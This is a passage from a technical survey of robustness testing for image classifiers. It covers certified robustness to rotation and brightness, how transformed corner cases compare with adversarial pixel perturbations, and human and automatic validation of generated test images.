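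An image without a proof may not be a corner case. Yang and colleagues also tested driving networks under rotations of up to 2 degrees. For a normally trained network, the proven range of steering angles averaged 180 degrees wide, which is the whole scale. The proof therefore ruled out no steering angle, but it also did not show that the car would swerve. For the network trained with their method, the average width was 5.43 degrees. VeriVis does not leave this uncertainty, because each violation comes with an image that anyone can test again.

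A more precise approach keeps track of how each pixel depends on the parameter. In the brightness example, both pixels equal 0.5 + β, where β is the shift, and subtracting them gives exactly 0. Under rotation, a pixel's value follows a curve, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how their tool, Super-DeepG, finds the lower line:

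1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fits a line that is never above those values.
2. It calculates a limit L on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change as the angle changes.
3. It lowers the line far enough to stay below the curve between the samples too.

If the gap is r in the middle of an interval of width w, it cannot fall below r − L·w/2 anywhere in the interval. With a gap of 0.02, a limit L of 0.5 per degree and an interval of 0.1 degrees, the lowest possible gap is −0.005, so the tool lowers the line by 0.005. The proof depends on L, because without that limit the curve could dip below the line between any two samples.

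### Networks and ranges now within reach

Super-DeepG made such proofs much faster. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, it took 0.40 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while DeepG, the older tool it builds on, took 211 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) had already tightened DeepG's limits by using several line segments instead of one, but its solver was slow on larger networks.

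| Dataset | Changes allowed, either way | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 98% | 98% | Cohen and colleagues |
| MNIST | Scale 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.1% | 92.6% | Yang and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 74% | 65% | Cohen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Scale 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 71.3% | 42.3% | Yang and colleagues |
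| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation 5° | 59% | 18% | Cohen and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation 5° | 32.2% | 17.4% | Yang and colleagues |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in the table have only two or three convolutional layers. The ones Cohen and colleagues used were also trained on adversarial perturbations and transformed copies, so their results are weak evidence about a network trained only on upright digits.

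The brightness ranges are tiny. A shift of 0.01 is about two and a half levels on the scale from 0 to 255, and a shift of 0.001 is a quarter of a level, which would disappear with rounding to whole numbers. VeriVis covered shifts of 100 levels but did not combine them with the other three changes.

A low certified share can also come from loose limits. Cohen and colleagues certified 86% of the images when they cut the MNIST range into pieces of 6 degrees, and 98% on the same network when they used pieces of 1 degree. At least 12 of the 100 images were therefore safe but could not be certified with the larger pieces.

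None of these proofs covers a full-size ImageNet classifier. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) handle networks as large as ResNet152 and vision transformers, but they estimate the limit on how fast the output can change instead of deriving it. Their result is provably correct only under certain conditions, although they found no wrong verdicts on a large set of benchmarks. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) searches for the worst combination of transformations by repeatedly dividing the parameter space. The search does not need this limit, but without one, it cannot rule out a worse combination if it stops after finitely many steps. For brightness alone, VeriVis's method is practical even for a large current model, because 200 runs are enough.

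Camera movement is harder to check than rotation within the picture. When a camera turns sideways, a flat road sign changes shape in the image, with one side growing relative to the other. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the line method to such changes. On MNIST, they verified 76% of images for turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. For a classifier used to tell pilots whether a runway is visible, they verified only 1% of images under rotations of 1 degree.

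### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee applies to one image, one transformation, one parameter range and one method of computing the new pixels. The 65% for CIFAR-10 means that 65 of 100 test images each passed a separate check. This result does not extend to new photographs, each of which needs its own check. For a new photograph, the check can show that the label stays the same throughout the range, but not that the label is correct.

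A proof also depends on how the program computes pixel values. A proof for bilinear interpolation does not cover a program that copies the nearest pixel. It also assumes unrounded values, so rounding can push a pixel slightly outside the proven limits. The filler at the image's edge can also affect whether an image can be verified. For camera turns of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues verified 34% of images with black filler and 42% when they repeated or mirrored the picture's edge.

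Separate guarantees for rotation and brightness do not rule out failures that occur only when both change together. To rule those out, the tester has to check both ranges jointly, as Yang and colleagues did with up to five kinds of change at once.

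## How transformed corner cases differ from adversarial perturbations

The proofs above cover ranges of rotation, scale and brightness. Most research on making classifiers fail instead deals with small pixel changes within a norm ball, where an attacker looks for an adversarial perturbation. A network can withstand nearly every change of one kind and still fail on nearly every image under the other.

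### Two changes to one photograph

A 32 by 32 pixel colour image, such as one from CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose a tester brightens the image by adding 40/255 to every value, while an attacker changes each value by up to 8/255 in whichever direction misleads the network.

| | Brightness shift of 40/255 | Perturbation within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produces it | A person with an image editor, or a change in exposure | A program that uses the network's gradients |
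| Free numbers | 1 | 3,072 |
| Largest change to one value | 40/255 | 8/255 |
| L2 size | About 8.7 | At most about 1.74 |
| Visibility | Obvious, but looks like ordinary lighting | Hard to see without the original |
| Dependence on one network | The tester can choose the shift without any network | The attacker fits the pattern to one network |

If no value clips, the brightness shift has an L2 size of √3,072 × 40/255, or about 8.7. The brightened picture is about five times as far from the original as the attacker's picture, though it may be the more ordinary image.

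When a transformation moves the picture, the Lp size of the change depends on what the picture shows. Shifting an image of alternating black and white pixel columns sideways by one pixel changes every value by 1 and gives an L2 size of 55.4, the largest possible for an image with these dimensions. The same shift leaves a plain blue image unchanged. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that images a small Lp distance apart look alike, but so can images a large distance apart.

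The smaller change can do more damage because the attacker chooses 3,072 numbers separately, while the brightness shift has only one. For example, if a unit has a weight of 0.01 for half of the 3,072 values and −0.01 for the other half, the brightness shift doesn't change its sum, because the weights add up to zero. The attacker raises the values with positive weights by 8/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount, which changes the sum by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker chose the directions at random, the typical change would be only 0.017, and the change would reach a tenth of 0.96 less than once in ten million tries.

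Some adversarial perturbations are visible. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) write in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* that people can see differences of 5 to 10 grey levels when they compare two images. A limit of 8/255, or 8 grey levels, is within that range. Attacks on MNIST often allow changes of 0.3, or 76 levels, which leave obvious grey marks on the background.

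Adversarial perturbations also vary in how much they depend on one network. Graese and colleagues had 10,000 perturbed digits, all of which their LeNet misclassified. After they trained the network further on a mixture of clean and slightly transformed digits, it classified 57% of the perturbed digits correctly. However, *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) notes that a perturbation made for one neural network can also fool classifiers that work in a completely different way. Transformed corner cases depend on the network too, but a tester can produce candidate images before the network exists.

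### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

Engstrom and colleagues treated rotation and translation as an attack. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for their 299-pixel ImageNet photographs. For each image x with the label y, they looked for the three numbers that maximise the network's loss L:

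max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y)

Here θ is the angle and δu and δv are the shifts. They tried three ways of finding the maximum:

- A gradient search started at a random setting and took 200 steps in the direction that increased the loss.
- A grid search tried 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, which makes 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations.
- A worst-of-k search drew k random settings and kept the one on which the network did worst.

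| Accuracy of ordinary networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient search did no better on CIFAR-10 than a single random setting, and hardly better on ImageNet. To explain this, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, and found many low peaks. A search that only goes uphill stops at the nearest one. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. Pixel attacks rarely have this problem, so gradients find nearly the worst perturbation within a norm ball.

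Ten random settings were more effective, and they need only the network's predictions. The results also show that some images are much more fragile than others. On CIFAR-10, 20.1% of images were classified correctly under all ten settings, but fewer than 1% would have been if every image had the same 60.9% chance under each setting. On ImageNet, the figure was 47.8%, compared with about 1% by the same calculation.

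Many MNIST digits are misclassified only when they are rotated and shifted together. The grid search reduced accuracy to 89.8% with shifts alone and to 71.0% with rotations alone, so the two changes separately caused errors on at most 39.2% of the digits. The combined search caused errors on 74.0%, so at least a third of the digits failed only when both changes were applied.

These networks are old and fairly small, but newer designs also fail in the worst case. Michaeli and Soudry moved ImageNet photographs by up to 6 whole pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if the network was right at all 169 positions. By this measure, the "nano" version of the XCiT transformer lost 25% of its accuracy and the larger "small" version lost 14%. The versions that Michaeli and Soudry redesigned lost 2% and less than 1%.

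### Black corners and cut-off edges

Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps at the edges with black, so the black areas or the lost content might have caused the errors. They therefore padded the images with black so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content cannot be the main cause.

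They also filled the gaps by mirroring the edge of the picture. In this comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 5.4% of images in the worst case with mirrored edges and on 8.1% with black ones. (The main results give 2.8% for black fill, although the paper describes the set-up as the same.)

The fill mattered more for networks trained on rotated and shifted images. One trained only with black fill had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% with black fill and 40.6% with mirrored edges. Networks trained with mirrored edges did worse with black fill. These networks had therefore partly learned to handle the fill they were trained with, rather than tilted objects.

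### Defences against rotation and shift

Engstrom and colleagues first tried ordinary augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift to every training image. They then tried worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each image and trains only on the version with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

| Worst-case accuracy in the grid search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
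|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Ordinary training without random crops | – | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.5% |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. Worst-of-10 training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without this loss, probably because it trains the network on settings the network still gets wrong, whereas random settings are often ones the network already handles.

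Voting leaves training unchanged. The network classifies several versions of the input, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and the most common answer becomes the output. Voting can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.4%, and on MNIST, worst-case accuracy fell from 26.0% to 18.8%. Voting worked much better on networks that had already trained on transformed images. The table gives the best voting result for each dataset, which for MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from training with a wider range of rotations, up to 40 degrees.

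A network's design can also make it more robust to geometric transformations. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that networks with rotation built into their filters were significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But such designs often work for only one transformation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that averaging each activation map over all positions made networks much more robust to shifts, but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling.

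### Resistance to one kind of change rarely carries over

Engstrom and colleagues found that training networks on small pixel changes (L-infinity perturbations) gave little or no protection against rotation and shift, which suggests that the two kinds of failure have different causes. On CIFAR-10, this training raised worst-case accuracy under rotation and shift only from 2.8% to 6.0%, and accuracy on unchanged images fell to 80.2%. On MNIST, worst-case accuracy fell from 26.0% to 1.2%.

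Testing rotation and shifts separately shows that the harm on MNIST came from shifts. Under shifts alone, the network trained on perturbations fell to 34.1% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 89.8%. Under rotation alone, it was about as accurate as the ordinary network, at 72.0% against 71.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured both kinds of robustness in the same networks, using 1,000 test images. Their pixel attacks allowed changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and they used the same ranges of rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the averages they report.

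| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, rotation and shift | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| On pixel attacks | 91% | 0% | 71% | 9% |
| On rotations and shifts | 0% | 95% | 0% | 83% |

Each type of training protected the network against the changes it covered and almost no others. The ordinary MNIST network scored 0% under rotation and shift, while Engstrom and colleagues' network scored 26% over the same ranges, so worst-case results can vary a lot between networks and searches.

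Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. In their artificial task, the label y is +1 or −1 and each input is a grid of numbers. One strong number is close to y. The many others are noisy, with an average only slightly above zero when y is +1 and slightly below when it is −1. A classifier can rely on the strong number, or it can add up the weak ones. The conflict arises in two steps:

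1. An attacker who may change every number slightly can reverse the averages of all the weak numbers, while the strong one hardly changes. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the strong number.
2. An attacker who may rotate and shift the grid can move the strong number to any of N places, where it is hard to tell from the noise. A classifier that resists this attack has to ignore those places and add up the remaining weak numbers.

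No classifier can resist both attacks on this task. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of possible shifts (49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction). Tramèr and Boneh stress that this task is much simpler than real data, so the proof shows that the two kinds of robustness can conflict, but not that they must conflict on real photographs.

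Their experiments suggest that the conflict is milder in practice. They trained networks on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image. When the tester could choose either attack, the MNIST network classified 83.8% of images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 65.7%. Without the conflict, the figures could have been 91.4% and 71.0%. Most images were safe from both attacks or from neither, which suggests that some images are easier to classify robustly.

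Attacks that mixed the two kinds of change lowered accuracy further. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift with a weaker pixel perturbation, accuracy fell to 62.6% on MNIST and 56.0% on CIFAR-10. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared other ways of training networks for both kinds of change. Its best method did worse than specialised networks in all but one of the settings it tested.

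These direct comparisons date from 2017 to 2022, and newer robustness studies often test only one of the two kinds of change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, including large current ones, on masks, noise, weather effects and artistic styles, but not on perturbations bounded by an Lp norm. They found that models with ten times as many parameters had an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. This is little evidence of whether a large model that is robust to visible changes is also robust to small computed ones.

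### Twenty-four transformations used as attacks

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, extended the worst-of-k search to 24 changes in five groups: geometry, random noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and weather. They drew 50 random settings for each photograph and each type of change, and counted the photograph as correctly classified only if the network was right on the worst one. Gradient search again had little success, because the loss for these changes also had many peaks.

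Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 68.4% of unchanged ImageNet photographs and 21.4% of the worst cases, averaged over the 24 attacks. They had trained it without augmentation, so a standard network would probably have done better. Average worst-case accuracy was 14.6% for noise, 15.7% for weather, 21.0% for geometry, 28.8% for blur and 33.7% for brightness and contrast. The paper lists these five figures as results for its smaller, ten-class dataset, but they fit the 21.4% ImageNet average, which suggests they are ImageNet results. The most damaging attack, a coarse random noise, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

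Training on one transformation helped mainly against similar ones. Networks trained on a geometric change gained an average of 21 points against other geometric changes on the ten-class dataset, and 10 points on ImageNet. When the training and test transformations came from different groups, the average effect on ImageNet was negative, at −0.25 points. Robustness therefore also depends on the type of transformation, and a network that handles rotation well may be no better at handling fog.

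When Sehwag and colleagues trained one network on all 24 changes, choosing one at random for each image, the worst-case average rose to 50.0% and accuracy on unchanged photographs rose to 71.8%. They found that training on one random setting per image worked about as well as training on the worst of ten. On ImageNet, however, Engstrom and colleagues found that worst-of-10 training was far better. Sehwag and colleagues used a ten-class dataset, and this easier task may hide the difference.

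Training on transformed images did not protect against adversarial perturbations. On the ten-class dataset, a network trained on all the transformations classified 0% of images correctly under perturbations of up to 2/255. When Sehwag and colleagues added such perturbations to the training, accuracy under them rose to 64%, while accuracy on transformed images fell by only 1% to 5%. One network can therefore learn to resist both, at least with ten classes and a very small limit on pixel changes, but only if its training includes both.

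### Rotating an adversarial image

Researchers have found that applying ordinary transformations to adversarial images often restores the right label. The unit with weights of 0.01 and −0.01 suggests why. The attacker matched the direction of each change to the sign of that value's weight. If the image shifts by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring value's weight instead. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effect on the sum falls from 0.96 to roughly 0.017. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so part of the pattern's effect remains after the shift.

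To test whether a perturbation would survive scanning, Graese and colleagues printed and scanned one image and estimated how the process had changed it. They then simulated those changes on 10,000 adversarial digits and on the ordinary MNIST test set.

| Change before classification | Adversarial digits right | Ordinary digits right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98.96% |
| Slight noise | 28.41% | 98.95% |
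| Blur | 58.60% | 98.70% |
| Shift by one column | 65.29% | 94.95% |
| Crop by one pixel and resize | 78.28% | 98.35% |
| All four | 79.68% | 97.66% |
| Five crops, scores added up | 90.94% | 98.67% |
| Conversion to pure black and white | 99.24% | 98.76% |

The one-column shift corrected the network's answers on about 6,500 adversarial digits but reduced its correct answers on ordinary digits by about 400. The same transformation can therefore undo adversarial failures and create corner cases.

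Graese and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are no threat to systems that read text, but their experiment is weak support for this. The attack increased ε only until each label changed, so most of the digits were probably just over the decision boundary and easy to push back. The attack also was not designed to withstand a shift or a blur. Conversion to black and white works on MNIST because the digits are already almost pure black and white, but it would destroy a photograph. On ImageNet, the combined changes restored the right label for 63% of 15,000 adversarial images. Graese and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who submits a digital file avoids the camera or scanner.

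They also argue that a car sees a road sign in many frames and would seldom misread most of them. Assuming a 10% chance of error per frame, they estimate the chance of 15 errors in 30 frames at about one in a million, though their formula gives about one in six million. The calculation treats the frames as independent, but consecutive frames of the same sign are nearly identical.

In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019) detected adversarial images by measuring how much small rotations changed a classifier's scores. The classifier sorted photographs into 15 classes. Rotating an image by half a degree changed the score for its original label by an average of about 0.5 percentage points for clean images and about 33 points for adversarial ones. For one adversarial photograph, the score for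 "submarine" fell from 73% to 13%. By repeating the test at many small angles, they correctly identified up to 96.85% of unseen images as clean or adversarial.

Mekala and colleagues tested their detector only against the fast gradient sign method, but an attacker can design a perturbation that still works after rotation. They mention a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle regardless of the camera angle. A detector that relies on rotation could also raise false alarms on clean images whose classification changes easily when they are rotated. The network they tested had trained on transformed copies, which probably made its answers on clean images unusually stable.

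In *Image Transformation can make Neural Networks more robust against Adversarial Examples*, Dang and Matsui (2019) rotated ten adversarial 1s and ten adversarial 6s by up to 90 degrees and reported the best angle for each. For the 1s, the best angle ranged from 10 to 38 degrees, and one digit scored only 48.7% for the right class even at its best angle. Choosing the best angle requires knowing the right class, so a system in use could not do it.

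More recent defences apply small transformations without knowing the label. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) reports that small shifts restore some of the accuracy a ResNet-50 loses under attack, and that rotations help less, partly because they require interpolation. *SmoothShift* (2026) finds a similar effect in models that answer questions about pictures: shifts, rotation and scaling all weaken pixel attacks. Its tests cover only attacks that don't take the defence into account.

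### Where the line lies

There is a good case for calling a deliberately chosen rotation adversarial, as Engstrom and colleagues do. They define an adversarial example as any image that looks similar to the original but gets a different label, and a small pixel distance is only one kind of similarity. Like a pixel attack, their grid search is meant to find the permitted change that harms the network most. Serban and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs intentionally crafted to fool a model, and a rotation from a grid search meets that definition too.

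Other authors use adversarial terms more broadly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes work in which edits to rotation or scale produce "semantic adversarial examples". Zimmerli and colleagues call their masks and weather effects attacks, although these changes aren't fitted to a particular model.

Failure rates support distinguishing transformed corner cases from adversarial perturbations by how the change was selected. With the same CIFAR-10 network and the same range of rotations and shifts, accuracy was 60.9% for a random setting and 2.8% for the worst of 775 settings. Only the selection differed, so it accounts for the 58-point gap. A published failure rate for rotations therefore means little unless readers know how the angles were chosen.

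Selection is a less useful criterion for a single image. Suppose a network misreads a 7 that leans by 22 degrees. The image could have come from a grid search, a random draw, or a crooked sheet of paper in a scanner, and the pixels might be the same in all three cases. If only the first is adversarial, nobody can tell whether the image is adversarial without knowing how it was produced. Serban and colleagues concede a related point, that a network's low robustness exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

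Neither criterion classifies mixed cases cleanly. DeepXplore used gradients to choose between brightening and darkening a whole image, so an adversarial method produced an ordinary change in lighting. Conversely, Sehwag and colleagues' noise attacks alter pixels individually, as a perturbation does, but the attacker only picks the worst of 50 random draws and controls none of the pixels directly.

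A third criterion is how likely a failure is to occur when nobody is searching for one. For a rotation or a brightness shift, this is the share of permitted settings that fail, or 1 minus the per-point robustness. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, about 10% of the correctly classified MNIST digits failed at a fifth or more of the grid settings. Ten randomly drawn settings would include a failure 89% of the time for a digit that fails at exactly a fifth of them, but only about 1% of the time for a digit that fails at one of the 775.

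For pixel perturbations, the share of harmful changes can be far smaller. If each of the 3,072 values can move up or down by as many as 8 whole levels, there are 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, possible changes. An attacker with access to gradients can find a harmful one in a few steps, but sensor noise of the same size would almost never produce one.

This criterion handles the mixed cases better. A lighting change that DeepXplore found counts as ordinary if many similar changes also cause errors, and a noisy picture counts as ordinary if most noise of that strength causes an error. The distinction is a matter of degree, and the result depends on the range of settings and how often each one occurs. Few cameras tilt by 30 degrees as often as by 2, so testing evenly spaced angles can overstate the risk from large ones.

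The working definition of a synthesized corner case does not restrict how the tester chooses θ, so a rotation found by grid search can be both a synthesized corner case and an adversarial example. A computed pixel perturbation is only an adversarial example, because it has thousands of parameters and a transformation has a few. The worst-case accuracy of 2.8% is the relevant figure for a system that attackers may target. If nobody is trying to fool the system, the 60.9% accuracy for random settings is more relevant, though it is still based on every angle up to 30 degrees being equally likely.

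## Human judgements of whether the image keeps its label

Random draws, grid searches and exhaustive checks all rely on the assumption that a transformed image keeps its seed's label, so some of the failures they find may not be real. A 6 rotated 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a digit brightened until the whole image is white is no longer visible. Neither image meets the third condition of the working definition, that people still give it the seed's label.

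### Invalid images and changed labels

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. By this definition a white square is invalid, while an upside-down 6 is valid even though its label has changed to 9. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since a heavily edited photograph of a dog can look unnatural and still obviously show a dog.

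Testers can find images that no longer show a digit, such as the white square, by asking people "Is this a digit?" To find images that now show a different digit, such as the 6, they have to ask "Which digit is this?" Both kinds of image inflate the failure count.

### What people saw in 1,080 generated images

Riccio and Tonella ran five test input generators and asked people about the generated images. For every image, the prediction of the classifier under test differed from the seed's label.

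- DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, or covers parts of it.
- DLFuzz adds slight noise to the pixels.
- SINVAD and Feature Perturbations produce images with a generative model, a network that has learned to make pictures like those in a dataset.
- DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves, moves the points that control them, and turns the result back into pixels.

Each generator produced 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from the class 5. Each generator except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, from the class "pizza". Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and two of them judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or said that it was not a digit. For ImageNet, they chose between "pizza", the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Riccio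 and Tonella discarded images when the two people disagreed about whether they were valid.

In the table, "valid" is the share of images judged valid among those on which the two people agreed, and "label kept" is the share of valid images judged to have kept their label.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
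| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Converted to counts, these shares mean that people confirmed 362 of the 500 reported failures on MNIST. The label had changed in 97, 19 were invalid, and the two people disagreed on 22. On SVHN, people confirmed only 114 of 500, while 182 had a changed label, 70 were invalid, and the two people disagreed on 134. Changed labels were therefore much more common than invalid images on both sets of digits.

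Some of the SVHN losses may have little to do with the generators. House numbers cropped to 32 by 32 pixels are hard to read and often include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may disagree with the recorded label even before a generator alters the image. This could explain why only half of the valid images kept their label after DLFuzz added faint noise. The study also used only the digit 5 as a seed, and a 5 may turn into another digit more easily than a 0 does.

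None of the five generators rotates or shears an image. The closest to a transformation is DeepXplore's lighting change, which Riccio and Tonella found had turned some digits almost completely white or black. Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested the lighting change separately with four volunteers in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*. The volunteers judged 99% of the altered MNIST digits valid, but only 75% of the altered driving photographs. For the photographs, they were asked whether they could see the road well enough to steer.

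Riccio and Tonella suggest stopping a generator once the image is too far from its seed. Limiting each step is not enough, since many small steps can still turn the image into a white square. For a brightness change, the tester can limit the total shift.

### Images from a generative model

SINVAD's low scores for keeping the label follow from its design. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, built it around a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network turns an image into a list of numbers and a decoder network turns the list back into an image. For MNIST, SINVAD changes the 400 numbers in this list instead of the image's 784 pixels, so the decoder's output usually still looks like handwriting. It searches for the image whose list is closest to the seed's among those the classifier labels differently from the seed, so the result tends to lie between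 two classes.

Kang and colleagues wanted to know whether such images confuse people too. About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image looked like the seed's class and the class on the other side of the boundary, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

5 − |rating for one class − rating for the other|

A clear 7 might be rated 5 for "7" and 1 for "9", which gives a confusion score of 1. An image halfway between the two digits might be rated 3 for each, which gives a confusion score of 5. Static noise, rated 1 for each, would also score 5, so Kang and colleagues checked the sum of the ratings as well. The sum is 6 for both the clear 7 and the halfway image but only 2 for noise.

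On MNIST, the average sum was 6.12 for SINVAD's images and 6.24 for real test digits, so people accepted them as digits. But for 55% of the seeds, SINVAD's version was more confusing than the original and two adversarial versions of it. If people cannot tell whether a picture is a 7 or a 9, a classifier's answer of "9" is weak evidence of a fault. Such images are more useful for finding which classes a network mixes up.

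A generative model also reproduces the gaps in its training data. Kang and colleagues warn that a model trained on few faces from one ethnic group will rarely produce such faces. By the same reasoning, a model trained on upright digits will rarely produce a 7 turned by 40 degrees, whereas a rotation program can reliably produce one.

Human judgements of SINVAD's images vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers accepted only 52% of its MNIST images and none of its driving photographs, which were badly blurred. Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted all the MNIST images on which they agreed. The studies used different seeds and set-ups, so a generator has no fixed validity rate.

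### Automatic validators

Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers have built three main kinds of programs, called validators, that accept or reject generated images.

The developer trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so the validator rejects an image if its reconstruction error, the difference between the image and its rebuilt version, is too large. SelfOracle sets the cut-off from the errors on the training images, for example so that it would reject only one in 10,000 of them. DAIV instead picks the cut-off that best separates the training images from a second dataset of clearly wrong images, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier.

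**Distance in feature space.** A network turns each image x into a list of features φ(x), and the validator measures how far this is from the features of training images. DeepSVDD learns a centre c and a radius around it, and accepts x if

‖φ(x) − c‖² ≤ t

where the cut-off t comes from the radius. DeepKNN uses the distance to a near neighbour instead, the 50th closest training image in the case of MNIST. It can cope with a class that forms several separate clusters, which a single sphere cannot enclose tightly.

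**Multimodal language models** take images as well as text. The tester describes what counts as valid, supplies the image and asks for a yes or no.

Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV and SelfOracle with their human judgements and reported 78% agreement on average. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the images were valid. A rule that accepts every image would have agreed with people on an average of 96% of MNIST images, compared with 67% for DAIV and 83% for SelfOracle. On SVHN, the rule would have reached 81%, compared with 70% for DAIV and 76% for SelfOracle. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the four SINVAD images that people had agreed were meaningless.

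The validators did worst on DeepXplore's digits. People had agreed that 75 were valid and 18 were not. DAIV rejected 65 of the valid ones, and both validators accepted all 18 invalid ones. The valid digits often had a slightly grey background, which never occurs in MNIST but people ignore. The invalid ones may have passed because a nearly blank image is easy to reconstruct.

DAIV made a different error on SVHN. DeepJanus drew house numbers in plain black and white, and DAIV rejected all of them, although people agreed on 76 of the images and could read 46 of those.

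### Training a validator on human answers

DeepNaqqal, a validator from 2026, is trained directly on people's judgements. In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues took VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and replaced its last layers with new ones that classify images as "valid" or "invalid". They trained only the new layers, using 70% of the labelled images, and tested on the rest. The digit images came from Riccio and Tonella's study. For ImageNet, they generated 480 images and had 96 more people judge them.

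Invalid images were scarce, so the program made extra copies of images from under-represented groups, with small rotations, crops and colour changes. It kept a copy only if the classifier under test still misclassified it. The table shows how often each validator matched human judgements. The last row is calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
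| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
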